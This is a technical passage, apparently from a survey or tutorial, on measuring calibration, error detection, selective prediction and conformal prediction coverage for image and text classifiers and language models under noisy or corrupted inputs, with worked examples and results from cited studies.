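The ten photographs give a Brier score of 0.19. A model that stated 80% for every photograph would get 0.16 and an ECE of zero, so it would beat the original on both measures while giving no information about any particular photograph. A perfect forecast (100% for the eight right answers, 0% for the two wrong ones) also has an ECE of zero, so the ECE can't distinguish it from the constant forecast. The Brier score, which is 0 for the perfect forecast, can distinguish them because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities.

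Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable. Some use only the confidence in the chosen answer, as above, while others add up the squared errors for every label. If a model assigns a blurred cat 0.50 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.42 for fox, the first version gives 0.25 and the second 0.43. The formula in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) also divides by the number of labels. But the paper's published scores reach 0.94 on ImageNet, which would be impossible with that division because ImageNet has 1,000 labels.

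Calibration scores also depend on how "confidence" is defined. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) examined language models that return probabilities over fixed options along with a confidence value. For the models under 10 billion parameters, that value was one minus the ratio of the probabilities' entropy to its maximum. In one example, the chosen option had a probability of 0.896 but the confidence value was 0.632. If 90% of such answers are right, the probability is well calibrated, but the confidence value looks 27 percentage points too low.

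An estimator can score well on all these measures without taking the answer into account. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. One estimator was given each question's difficulty but assigned all ten answers the same confidence, right or wrong. Its ECE was 0.01, its Brier score 0.17 and its AUROC for errors 0.83.

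### Are errors or outliers ranked higher?

AUROC uses only the order of the scores. For errors,

AUROC = P(u_wrong > u_right) + ½ P(u_wrong = u_right),

where u_wrong and u_right are the uncertainty scores of a random wrong answer and a random right one. The ten photographs contain 2 wrong answers and 8 right ones, which makes 16 pairs. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 8 of them, so the AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing. Yet every grainy photograph has a higher uncertainty than every clean one, so the AUROC for noise is 1.00.

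A score that flagged only the two wrong answers would reverse the result, with 1.00 for errors and 0.50 for noise. Evidence that a score detects noise therefore doesn't establish that it detects wrong answers, or vice versa. Someone looking for dirty camera lenses needs a score that detects noise, while someone deciding whether to trust the label "cat" needs one that detects wrong answers.

The difference is easy to miss when a test set mixes clean and noisy inputs. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on 1,000 clean photographs and 60% accurate on 1,000 grainy ones, and an uncertainty score has one value for every clean photograph and a higher value for every grainy one. Its AUROC for errors is 0.75 on the whole set but 0.50 within each group, because the score separates the two groups without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones inside either. Computing the AUROC for errors separately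 at each noise severity reveals this problem.

The false alarm rate at a fixed detection rate measures performance at a single threshold instead of across the whole ranking. The tester sets the threshold to catch a chosen share of the errors or outliers, often 95%, and calculates the share of the other inputs that are also flagged. In the example, catching both wrong answers requires flagging every photograph with a confidence of 0.94 or lower. This includes 6 of the 8 right answers, so the false alarm rate is 75%.

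A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless at a particular threshold. If 90% of outliers score above every ordinary input and the other 10% score below every ordinary input, the AUROC is 0.90, but a threshold that catches 95% of the outliers also flags every ordinary input. The number of false alarms also depends on how common outliers are. With 100 outliers among 10,000 inputs, a detector that catches 95% of the outliers and flags 5% of the ordinary inputs raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

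### Does abstaining help?

In selective prediction, the model answers only the inputs it is most confident about. If it answers the k most confident of N, the answered share is k/N and the risk is the error rate among those k. Papers usually call the plot of risk against answered share a risk-coverage curve, where "coverage" means the answered share and is unrelated to the coverage of prediction sets.

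| Photographs answered | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0% | 33% | 20% | 14% | 25% | 20% |

If the model abstains on all five grainy photographs, its error rate stays at 20%, so perfect noise detection doesn't help the user. On a good curve, the error rate would fall steadily as the model answered less often.

The area under the curve, computed here as the average risk over the ten possible shares of inputs answered, is 0.18. Random abstention would give 0.20 on average and perfect abstention 0.03. Both values depend on the model's accuracy, so the unscaled area partly reflects accuracy too. The prediction rejection ratio removes most of this effect by rescaling the area so that random abstention scores 0 and perfect abstention scores 1, and the example scores 0.14 on this scale.

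The area also averages over shares of answered inputs that nobody would choose. If a service can pass 10% of its inputs to a person, its developers should compare methods by their risk when answering the other 90%. A method with a worse area may have a lower risk at that point.

### How the ranking changed with severity in 2019

Many later studies followed the pattern set by Ovadia and colleagues, who compared a plain softmax network with several alternatives, including Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by one constant, fitted on held-out data, before the softmax. It changes the confidences but not the predicted labels.

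For images, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 16 types of corruption at five severities, making 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The table gives the quartiles of the ECE over these versions, so each dataset's rows run roughly from mild to severe corruption.

| ECE | Plain softmax | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
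| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling did better than the ensemble when the damage was mild but much worse when it was severe. Temperature scaling uses a constant fitted to correct overconfidence on clean images, and that constant doesn't change when overconfidence grows. Dropout had the lowest ECE on both datasets when the damage was mild, and the ensemble had the lowest when it was severe, so a test at a single severity could have favored either method.

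The ranking of methods also depended on the measure. Ensembles had the best Brier scores throughout. Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling. This is true of the ECE in this table but not of the Brier score on ImageNet, where dropout's median of 0.754 was worse than temperature scaling's 0.726 and the plain network's 0.733. Dropout improved calibration there but made the predictions worse overall.

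Extra network size did not explain the ensembles' advantage, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or severe damage. Most of the gain came from the first five members. The ranking was different on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, where stochastic variational inference did best under heavy distortion. This method learns a distribution over each network weight. It was the least accurate method on the undistorted digits, and Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on larger problems.

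The text test did not add noise at increasing levels. The researchers trained a small recurrent network on ten of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, then tested it on the ten held-out topics and on sentences from an unrelated collection. They call the posts on held-out topics "shifted", but none of the ten training labels applies to those posts or to the unrelated sentences, so both groups consist of outliers. Most methods were most uncertain about the unrelated sentences. Only the ensembles were consistently more uncertain about posts on the held-out topics than about posts on the training topics.

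### Text classifiers under a change of domain

More recent evidence on text gives less support to any single method. Khallaf and Sharoff's multilingual study favoured dropout over softmax confidence on new sources and languages. They judged methods partly by how much macro F1 rose when the classifier abstained on its 1, 5, 10 or 15% most uncertain texts. Nearly every method brought a gain on familiar data, with no clear winner. On new data the gains were smaller and erratic, and abstaining by a distance-based score sometimes lowered F1.

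How reliable the Mahalanobis distance looks depends heavily on the test. Khallaf and Sharoff call it the most reliable and consistent score across languages and measures, but it was among the scores that varied widely on the new data. Dropout was steady but slower. Its 20 runs took about 21 seconds per batch of test data, compared with 1.6 seconds for one softmax run and 5.8 for the Mahalanobis distance.

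Khallaf and Sharoff also checked whether the measures agree. AUROC for errors ranked the methods much like the normalised area under the risk curve, with a Kendall's tau between 0.57 and 0.80 depending on the language. Its correlation with the ECE was close to zero (between −0.17 and 0.00). This is partly to be expected, because AUROC and ECE measure different things. But Khallaf and Sharoff also had to turn every score into a confidence by rescaling it and subtracting it from one. A rescaled distance is not meant to be a probability, so its ECE reflects the rescaling more than the method.

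### Language models and altered prompts

Current language models still make more mistakes on noisy text. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy on multiple-choice tests by several points, even for the largest models it tested. A test of uncertainty methods should therefore check whether their uncertainty scores rise as accuracy falls.

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 methods on two 2024 models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. They changed one character in each trivia or maths question, then two. For most methods the prediction rejection ratio barely changed, so wrong answers still ranked about as high in uncertainty as before. This suggests that most of the methods can handle ordinary typos, but most studies of noisy text use far more noise. Telling the models to be confident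 and avoid hesitation harmed the methods' performance more than the typos did.

A stable ranking doesn't guarantee a stable threshold. Bakman and colleagues chose thresholds on one set of questions to catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured the share those thresholds caught on another set. Their average recall error is the mean of |target share − actual share| over all targets from 0 to 100%. The table gives some results for Llama-3-8B on trivia questions.

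| Method | Threshold from similar trivia questions | Threshold from maths questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 3 points | 10 points |
| Semantic entropy (entropy over groups of sampled answers with the same meaning) | 4 points | 7 points |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 4 points | 26 points |
| Asking the model for a confidence from 0 to 1 | 17 points | 28 points |

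A user who asked to catch 80% of wrong answers could therefore catch a very different share, even if the AUROC looked good. This experiment changed the kind of question but not the spelling, so it doesn't show how far typos move a threshold. A tester can find out by choosing the threshold on clean questions and measuring the recall error on misspelled ones.

Xia and colleagues kept the question fixed but reworded the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". Across 10 confidence methods and 11 language models, confidence in the same answer hardly changed. They measured robustness as one minus the standard deviation of the confidence over prompts that led to equivalent answers. On two of their question sets, the methods averaged between 0.89 and 0.99.

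A robustness score means little on its own, because a method that always gave the same confidence would score a perfect 1. Xia and colleagues therefore also measured sensitivity, which is how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity on the same two sets was between 0.00 and 0.25, and usually below 0.10. One method scored exactly 0.00 on both because it reads only the question, before the model has answered. It still had the best average rank over all the measures, which is a good reason to distrust average ranks.

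Rewording can also be part of the uncertainty method. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) paraphrased each question several ways and used the spread of the answers to estimate uncertainty, which improved calibration on question answering. Such a method has an advantage on a test set built from paraphrases, so the comparison also needs another kind of noise.

### A noise test for language-model judges

To test a language model that labels or grades text, Khomiakov and Frellsen propose adding noise and checking that the model's accuracy falls. They call this "noise-response calibration", which suggests that the model's confidence should fall, but they measure accuracy.

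The procedure runs the judge five times at each noise level, fits a straight line to accuracy against noise, and accepts the judge only if the slope is significantly below zero. GPT-5 mini passed on all four sentiment datasets. On tables of numbers with added Gaussian noise, it passed on only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 tasks where the answer is a number.

Khomiakov and Frellsen suspect that where noise made no difference, the judge relied on memorised data or shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that the judge was barely better than guessing on those tasks, so it had little accuracy to lose. Median accuracy on clean data was lower for those tasks than for the others (62% against 69%), though the 95% interval for the difference ran from −4 to 19 points. Some of the 49 passes may be luck. Each task could pass on either of two types of noise, and 17 passed on only one.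 If noise had no effect on any task and the two tests were independent, about 13 of the 138 would pass at the 5% level.

The larger problem is that a judge can pass even if its confidence never falls. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% as noise rises and stated confidence stays at 95%, the accuracy slope is steep and the judge passes, although its overconfidence has grown from 5 points to 45. The tester could fix this with almost no extra work by recording confidence in the same runs, fitting a second line to it, and comparing the two slopes. If accuracy drops 40 points and confidence drops 35, the judge is responding appropriately to the noise.

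### Do noise and outliers raise different kinds of uncertainty?

Many researchers expect noise to raise aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity in the input) and outliers to raise epistemic uncertainty (gaps in what the model has learned). *probly* (2026) describes outlier detection as the usual proxy for the quality of an epistemic estimate, on the grounds that an input from an unseen source is the clearest case of ignorance.

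The expectation that noise raises aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty is doubtful even in theory. Blur that hides a cat's face raises aleatoric uncertainty because it removes information that no amount of training could restore. Grain that a person would ignore can confuse a network that never trained on grainy images. That uncertainty is epistemic, because training on such images would reduce it. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024) adds noise to text to simulate epistemic uncertainty.

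The usual estimates are the average entropy of several runs for aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information for epistemic uncertainty. These don't necessarily match the expectation either. In the made-up outputs below, each run splits its probability between cat and fox.

| Input | Probability of cat in four runs | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
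| Grainy cat | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Bridge | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The grain raises both estimates, and the bridge raises only the aleatoric one, because the four runs agree on an even split.

Real estimates overlap in much the same way. *Position* (2025), a critique of the two categories, describes experiments in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates were almost perfectly correlated and performed about equally well, both at detecting outliers and at predicting disagreement among human annotators. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested two common ways of separating the two kinds of uncertainty, including the pair of estimates above, and found that neither succeeded. Ensembles trained from scratch came closest. On ImageNet their epistemic estimate behaved as intended, but their aleatoric estimate still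 responded to epistemic uncertainty.

A poor outlier AUROC is weak evidence against an epistemic estimate, because even a perfect estimate can score badly. As the training data grows, the range of models that fit it narrows, so separate training runs agree more and epistemic uncertainty shrinks, on outliers as well as on ordinary inputs. But a model trained on unlimited photographs of cats, dogs and foxes still has no label for a bridge. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) concludes that epistemic uncertainty and outlier detection address different problems. The argument is strongest for unlimited data, and ensembles trained on real datasets still disagree about many outliers.

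Errors in the outlier sets also affect the scores. In the *probly* comparison, evidential models, which predict a distribution over probabilities in a single run, were among the worst at detecting outliers. One of the comparison's two sets of near outliers was the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which is heavily contaminated with ImageNet objects. A method loses points on this set for correctly assigning those objects low uncertainty.

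Which estimate works best depends on the use. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information separated outliers most reliably. For selective prediction, an uncertainty measure built on the same loss as the task worked best.

Direct tests need data for which the true amount of each kind of uncertainty is known. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built 13 partly synthetic datasets in which the true uncertainty can be calculated. They point out that researchers still have no agreed definition of the two kinds, so the ranking of methods may depend on which definition is used to calculate the true values.

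A tester can check aleatoric and epistemic estimates separately on real photographs and texts. Aleatoric estimates should be higher for inputs that human raters disagree on. Epistemic estimates should fall on grainy photographs after the model trains on other grainy photographs, and should fall less on inputs with kinds of damage missing from the new training data. If the two estimates rise and fall together in both tests, the method is not separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

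## What standard conformal prediction does on noisy inputs

If a tester calibrates on clean photographs and tests on noisy ones, the coverage theorem no longer applies. In published tests, coverage has fallen by between a few percentage points and more than 80. The size of the drop depends on the noise, the model and the nonconformity score. The score also affects whether the prediction sets become empty or grow to hundreds of labels.

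### Where the proof breaks

The proof relies on a new score being equally likely to hold any rank among the calibration scores. This fails here because the scores of noisy inputs tend to rank near the top.

In the earlier example with nine calibration photographs, the threshold is the 8th smallest score, which covers a new clean photograph with probability 8/10. If grain raises the scores so that a grainy photograph's score behaves like the larger of two clean scores, the set contains the true label only when both clean scores are below the threshold. The first is below it with probability 8/10. If it is, the second is equally likely to fall in any of eleven positions among the other ten scores, and nine of those positions are below the threshold. Coverage is therefore 8/10 × 9/11, or about 65%. A larger calibration set wouldn't fix this, because coverage would approach 0.8², or 64%.

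### A bound on the lost coverage

The loss can't exceed a certain measure of how different the clean and noisy data are. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event:

d(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use it to bound the lost coverage, meaning the target minus the actual coverage:

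lost coverage ≤ (1/(n + 1)) Σᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ).

Here Z is the sequence of n calibration examples followed by the test example, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with the test example and the i-th calibration example swapped. If the data are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution and the bound is zero. The formula holds however the examples depend on each other. If they are independent, each term is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between a clean example and a noisy one.

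For split conformal prediction with independent examples, Correia and Louizos give a simpler bound of d on the loss of coverage. The threshold depends only on the calibration set, and for any fixed threshold, the probability that the score is at most that threshold differs by at most d between clean and noisy examples. Coverage on noisy inputs is therefore at least 1 − α − d.

This bound is rarely useful for visible noise. Suppose a classifier trained to detect grain labels 98% of grainy photographs and 4% of clean ones as "grainy". These rates differ by 0.94, so the distance is at least 0.94. (In general, the distance is at least 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, and the balanced accuracy here is 97%.) At a 90% target, the lower bound on coverage is therefore at most 0.90 − 0.94 = −0.04, so it guarantees nothing.

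To guarantee even 85% coverage, the distance would have to be 0.05 or less. At that distance, no classifier could tell clean from noisy inputs with a balanced accuracy above 52.5%. One classifier's failure to separate them doesn't prove the distance is small, because a better classifier might succeed.

### Measuring the distance between scores

Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that uses the nonconformity scores instead of the full examples. Conformal prediction uses examples only through their scores, and applying the same function to two distributions can't increase the total variation distance between them. Suppose every test photograph has a small stamp in one corner that the calibration photographs lack and the model ignores. The total variation distance between the two input distributions is 1, but the scores have the same distribution as they would without the stamp,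 so no coverage is lost.

For visible grain, the distance between scores is usually in between. The next table extends the invented results from the section on splitting and tuning, where a threshold of 0.62 covered 90% of clean photographs and 72% of grainy ones.

| Score of the true label | Clean | Grainy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.30 | 75% | 50% | −25 |
| 0.30 to 0.62 | 15% | 22% | +7 |
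| 0.62 to 0.80 | 6% | 12% | +6 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2% | 6% | +4 |
| Above 0.90 | 2% | 10% | +8 |

If there are no further differences within the rows, the distance is 0.25 and coverage must be at least 65%. Actual coverage is higher, at 72%, because the bound allows for the worst possible threshold, which here would be 0.30.

The score bound is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. Computing the scores of the true labels requires labelled noisy photographs, and a tester who has those can measure coverage directly.

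### Why LAC sets empty and APS sets grow

The adaptive prediction sets mentioned earlier, or APS, come from Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*. For a label y with probability p(y), the score is

APS score = (total probability of the labels ranked above y) + u · p(y),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn once for each input. Some researchers set u to 1, which gives the simpler version described earlier. LAC requires each label to reach a minimum probability, whereas APS goes down the ranking until it has collected enough probability.

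Suppose a model sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal, with a LAC threshold of 0.62 (a minimum probability of 0.38) and an APS threshold of 0.90. It gives one clean photograph a top probability of 0.96. It gives a noisy photograph probabilities of 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01.

| | Clean photograph | Noisy photograph |
|---|---|---|
| LAC set | 1 label | empty |
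| APS set | 1 label (94% of draws) or empty (6%) | 5 labels (40% of draws) or 6 (60%) |
| Chance that LAC covers the true label | 96% | 0% |
| Chance that APS covers the true label | 90% | 90% |

The last two rows assume that the model's probabilities are correct. Even then, LAC never covers the noisy photograph, while APS covers it as often as the clean one. Romano and colleagues show that with correct probabilities, the APS scores of the true labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every input. Clean and noisy scores then have the same distribution, so the distance between them is zero, even if the photographs look completely different.

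Their simulation with ten classes supports this. When they gave the methods the true probabilities, APS reached the target coverage even in the worst-covered region of the inputs, while using a single probability cut-off fell well short. APS isn't guaranteed to do this with estimated probabilities, though *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that it still tends to spread coverage more evenly than other methods.

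Overconfidence is the main danger for APS. If noise leads the model to put 0.96 on the wrong animal, both methods usually return that animal alone. APS sets grow only if the probabilities spread out, and they still lose coverage if the probabilities don't spread out enough.

LAC returns an empty set when no label is probable enough, while APS does so only when the top label's probability alone exceeds the threshold. The share of empty sets can therefore rise with noise under LAC and fall under APS. Always including the top label prevents empty sets and cannot lower coverage, but under LAC it also removes a possible warning that the input is noisy.

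### LAC on ImageNet-C

Octadion and colleagues calibrated on clean ImageNet photographs and tested on all 15 ImageNet-C corruption types at severities 3 and 5, with three random splits for each. Their standard settings are LAC, a 90% target and SimCLRv2, a network from 2020. On clean photographs, these settings gave 90% coverage with an average of 1.21 labels per set. The last column below gives the share of photographs whose set contained only wrong labels, which is 100% minus both the coverage and the share of empty sets.

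| Corruption and severity | Coverage | Mean set size | Empty sets | Only wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 3 | 84.1% | 1.35 | 6.3% | 9.6% |
| Brightness, 5 | 74.6% | 1.36 | 10.3% | 15.1% |
| Contrast, 3 | 60.0% | 1.30 | 17.1% | 22.9% |
| Contrast, 5 | 5.3% | 0.32 | 75.7% | 19.0% |
| Gaussian noise, 5 | 9.6% | 0.64 | 54.5% | 35.9% |
| Elastic distortion, 5 | 26.4% | 1.42 | 16.4% | 57.2% |
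| Average of 15 types, 3 | 56.4% | 1.27 | 18.3% | 25.3% |
| Average of 15 types, 5 | 27.9% | 0.96 | 37.6% | 34.5% |

None of the 30 combinations reached the target. In one example from the paper, the clean threshold was 0.966, so a label needed a probability of only 3.4% to enter the set. If the threshold was similar here, none of the 1,000 labels reached 3.4% on three quarters of the severity 5 contrast images.

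Octadion and colleagues conclude that a threshold set on clean images makes the method abstain on corrupted ones instead of giving narrow sets. This fits the contrast images but not the images with elastic distortion, which stretches and warps the picture. At severity 5, the elastic images had five times the coverage of the contrast images, but three times as many of their sets contained only wrong labels. A user who gets an empty set at least knows that something is wrong. The non-empty sets for the elastic images averaged 1.7 labels, so most would have looked like ordinary, fairly confident answers.

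Mean set size is misleading without the share of empty sets. On photographs with severity 5 snow, the sets averaged 1.00 labels, but 35% of them were empty and coverage was only 26%. A few very large sets can also raise the mean a lot, so the median is worth reporting too.

Coverage on noisy inputs depends on the network as well as the conformal method. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), Long, Zhao and colleagues ran 200 trials, each calibrating a ResNet-152 network on 1,000 clean photographs and testing it on corrupted versions of the other 49,000. With Gaussian noise, coverage fell from 87% at severity 1 to 50% at severity 5. Octadion and colleagues measured only 10% at severity 5 with the same corruption, score and target, so most of the gap probably comes from the networks.

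### APS on ImageNet-C

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested APS on CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three models that match images to written class names. They set u to 1 in APS and calibrated on half of the clean ImageNet validation photographs with a 90% target. For the corrupted test, they used 5,000 images and three corruptions (Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and motion blur).

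| APS coverage, average of three corruptions | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.5% | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 88.4% | 75.6% |
| SigLIP | 88.5% | 70.0% |

APS lost much less coverage than LAC, but its sets became very large. With severity 5 Gaussian noise, they contained between 146 and 271 labels on average, depending on the model, which makes them nearly useless to most people. Even with sets that large, APS's coverage on SigLIP was only 53%. LAC's coverage on the three models was between 15% and 32%.

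CLIP's high coverage came with larger prediction sets. Its probabilities are more spread out than those of the other two models, so its APS sets averaged 11.5 labels on clean photographs, compared with 5.5 for OpenCLIP and 5.0 for SigLIP. Spread-out probabilities offer some protection against noise, but they make the sets larger even when there is no noise.

APS also needs scores that sum to one. SigLIP scores each class independently, and APS sets built from those raw scores averaged 568 labels on clean photographs. Sharma and Dutta therefore applied a softmax to SigLIP's outputs, which reduced the average to 5.0.

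Large prediction sets can at least warn that the true label may be missing. Sharma and Dutta tested this on sketches of ImageNet classes instead of corrupted photographs. Sets with more than 100 labels contained the true label only 59–85% of the time, depending on the model. Keeping only sets with at most five labels left 47–74% of the sketches, with 88–90% coverage. That coverage was measured but isn't guaranteed, because selecting inputs by set size changes the population. Selecting by set size also worked no better than selecting by the model's top probability.

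### Comparing methods at matched set size

A method can always raise its coverage by returning larger sets, so higher coverage alone doesn't show that a method is better. Suppose APS covers 85% of grainy photographs with an average of 2.1 labels, while LAC with its clean threshold of 0.62 covers 72% with 1.3 labels. In the earlier invented results, raising the LAC threshold to 0.90 gave 90% coverage with 2.1 labels, so LAC covers 5 percentage points more than APS at the same average set size.

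A tester can match set sizes by adding a constant to a method's thresholds. Finding this constant doesn't require labels, so the tester can find it on unlabelled noisy inputs and measure coverage on a separate labelled set.

A comparison at matched size can't show whether a method chose a good threshold. If two methods differ only by a constant in their thresholds, matching removes the difference. On clean photographs, for example, the last step of Octadion and colleagues' method raised coverage from 89.6% to 89.9% and added 0.31 labels to the average set, but had no effect at matched size. A method that protects against noise only by raising its threshold would also appear to have no effect at matched size.

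Both comparisons are therefore necessary. Coverage and set size at the method's own threshold show what a user would get. Coverage at matched size shows whether the method ranks labels better or distributes them better between easy and hard inputs. If the matched size is below one label, many sets must be empty, and the comparison mostly shows which inputs get an empty set from each method.

### What averages hide

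The following two invented methods have the same average coverage over five severities.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 94% | 93% | 91% | 88% | 84% | 90% |
| Method B | 99% | 98% | 97% | 94% | 62% | 90% |

Method B produces oversized sets on mild noise, and the extra coverage there offsets its low coverage at severity 5. Someone who reports only average coverage would therefore conclude that both methods meet a 90% target.

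Averaging over noise types hides failures in the same way. SigLIP's APS coverage at severity 5 averages 70% but is only 53% for Gaussian noise, so the other two corruptions must average about 79%. In the LAC results, coverage at severity 5 averages 28% but ranges from 5% for contrast to 75% for brightness. The main results table should therefore have a row for every combination of noise type and severity, with coverage, mean and median set size, and the share of empty sets.

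Even those rows can hide failures in individual classes. When Sharma and Dutta blurred photographs of 196 car models, APS coverage stayed at about 91% until the harshest level, but the worst-covered car model had coverage of only 9–20% at every level. CLIP's worst-covered car model had coverage of 18% even on sharp photographs, so blur was not the only cause. Separating the effect of noise from existing difficulties requires a clean baseline for each class.

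Separate thresholds for each class don't necessarily help on noisy inputs if they are set using clean data. They raised worst-class APS coverage from about 20% to 52–55% on ordinary photographs, but with CLIP the worst class still had zero coverage on sketches. CLIP's accuracy on photographs was also a poor guide to which classes would have low coverage on sketches. Its coverage of each class on sketches had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with its accuracy on photographs, compared with 0.70 with its accuracy on sketches.

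### Texts and tasks with few labels

These coverage measurements all come from images, most with 1,000 possible labels, so they don't show how much coverage a text classifier loses when its inputs contain typos or replaced words. Many text tasks have only a few labels, which changes when LAC sets become empty. With K labels, the largest probability is at least 1/K, so a LAC set can't be empty if the threshold is at least 1 − 1/K, which is 0.999 for 1,000 labels and 0.5 for two.

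Suppose a film-review model gives a misspelled review a 60% probability of being positive and 40% of being negative. With a LAC threshold of 0.30, a label needs at least 70%, so the set is empty. With a threshold of 0.62, a label needs only 38%, so the set contains both labels. The threshold depends on the model's accuracy on clean reviews. At a 90% coverage target, a model that is clearly more than 90% accurate has a threshold below 0.5, because it gives more than 90% of the true labels a probability above 0.5. This means its sets can be empty but never contain both labels. A less accurate model has a threshold above 0.5, so it can return both labels but never an empty set.

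A better model can therefore have more empty sets and lower coverage on noisy reviews than a worse one. For two-label tasks, a tester should report the shares of empty, single-label and two-label sets separately, because an average set size of one could mean that every review got one label, or that half the sets were empty and half contained both labels.

### Do prediction sets help people label noisy images?

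Coverage doesn't measure whether a set is useful to the person who sees it. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues tested usefulness in an online experiment with 600 people (*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, 2024). Each person labelled 16 ImageNet photographs, 4 clean and 12 corrupted, and could choose any label. One group saw no predictions. The other groups saw either the model's top prediction with its softmax probability, its top ten predictions with their probabilities, or a conformal set.

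Zhang and colleagues produced the prediction sets with RAPS, a version of APS that penalises labels far down the ranking to keep sets small. They calibrated it on 25,000 clean photographs with a 95% coverage target. They then applied the five corruptions that reduced the model's accuracy most (defocus blur, glass blur, zoom blur, snow and frost) at maximum severity. They report that coverage remained good on these images because the sets became much larger.

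On clean photographs, people who saw conformal sets were less accurate than those who saw the top predictions. On corrupted photographs, the sets improved accuracy, especially small ones. People were willing to pay about the same for each kind of display and, if anything, undervalued the sets. They also tended to rely too much on the predictions, even when the model's probabilities were badly calibrated.

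The result on clean photographs is unsurprising because the top-ten list contained the true label 97.9% of the time, above the 95% target for the sets, and never had more than ten labels. Unlike that list, a conformal set can grow when photographs are corrupted. Zhang and colleagues mention probabilities only for the top-one and top-ten lists, so the sets may have been shown without them. If so, part of the sets' advantage on corrupted photographs may have come from not showing people misleading probabilities.

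It is uncertain how large the benefit would be in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues selected 80 photographs so that half were easy and half hard, and half had small prediction sets and half large ones, which isn't the mix a labeller would normally see. The benefit may also depend on the nonconformity score. With the LAC score and the network that Octadion and colleagues used, people labelling images with severity 5 contrast corruption would have received an empty set three times out of four.

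## Conformal methods that claim coverage under perturbation

Noise breaks the exchangeability that standard conformal prediction relies on, so a guarantee for noisy inputs needs another assumption. Researchers have tried four, and each supports a different claim.

| Assumption | Claim | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The noise changes each input by at most a fixed budget | Coverage even for the worst change within the budget | Larger sets, and often many model runs per input |
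| The noise follows a known random rule | Coverage for most changes that the rule produces | Many altered copies of each calibration example |
| The noisy score distribution lies within a fixed distance of the clean one | Coverage for every distribution within that distance | Larger sets, and someone has to supply the distance |
| Unlabelled noisy inputs are available | Full coverage under strict conditions, otherwise a weaker bound | Coverage and set size vary widely |

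### The worst change within a budget

Let r be the perturbation budget, measured as the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values). The calibration examples are clean, but an attacker may replace a test input X with any X̃ no further than r away. The claim is

P(Y ∈ C(X̃) for every X̃ with |X̃ − X| ≤ r) ≥ 1 − α.

The method finds the lowest nonconformity score each label could have on any image within r of the one it received, which includes the unseen clean image. A label goes into the set if this lowest score is at or below the threshold. The new set therefore contains every label that the ordinary set for the clean image would contain, and the ordinary set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

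These methods need a bound on how far a perturbation can move a score. An ordinary network may have no useful bound, because a tiny change to an image can move a probability from almost 0 to almost 1. Randomised smoothing provides one by averaging the score over many copies of the image, each with independent Gaussian noise. The noisy copies of two nearby images have largely overlapping distributions, so the images' average scores must be similar. Gendler and colleagues introduced smoothing into conformal prediction in 2022 with a method called RSCP.

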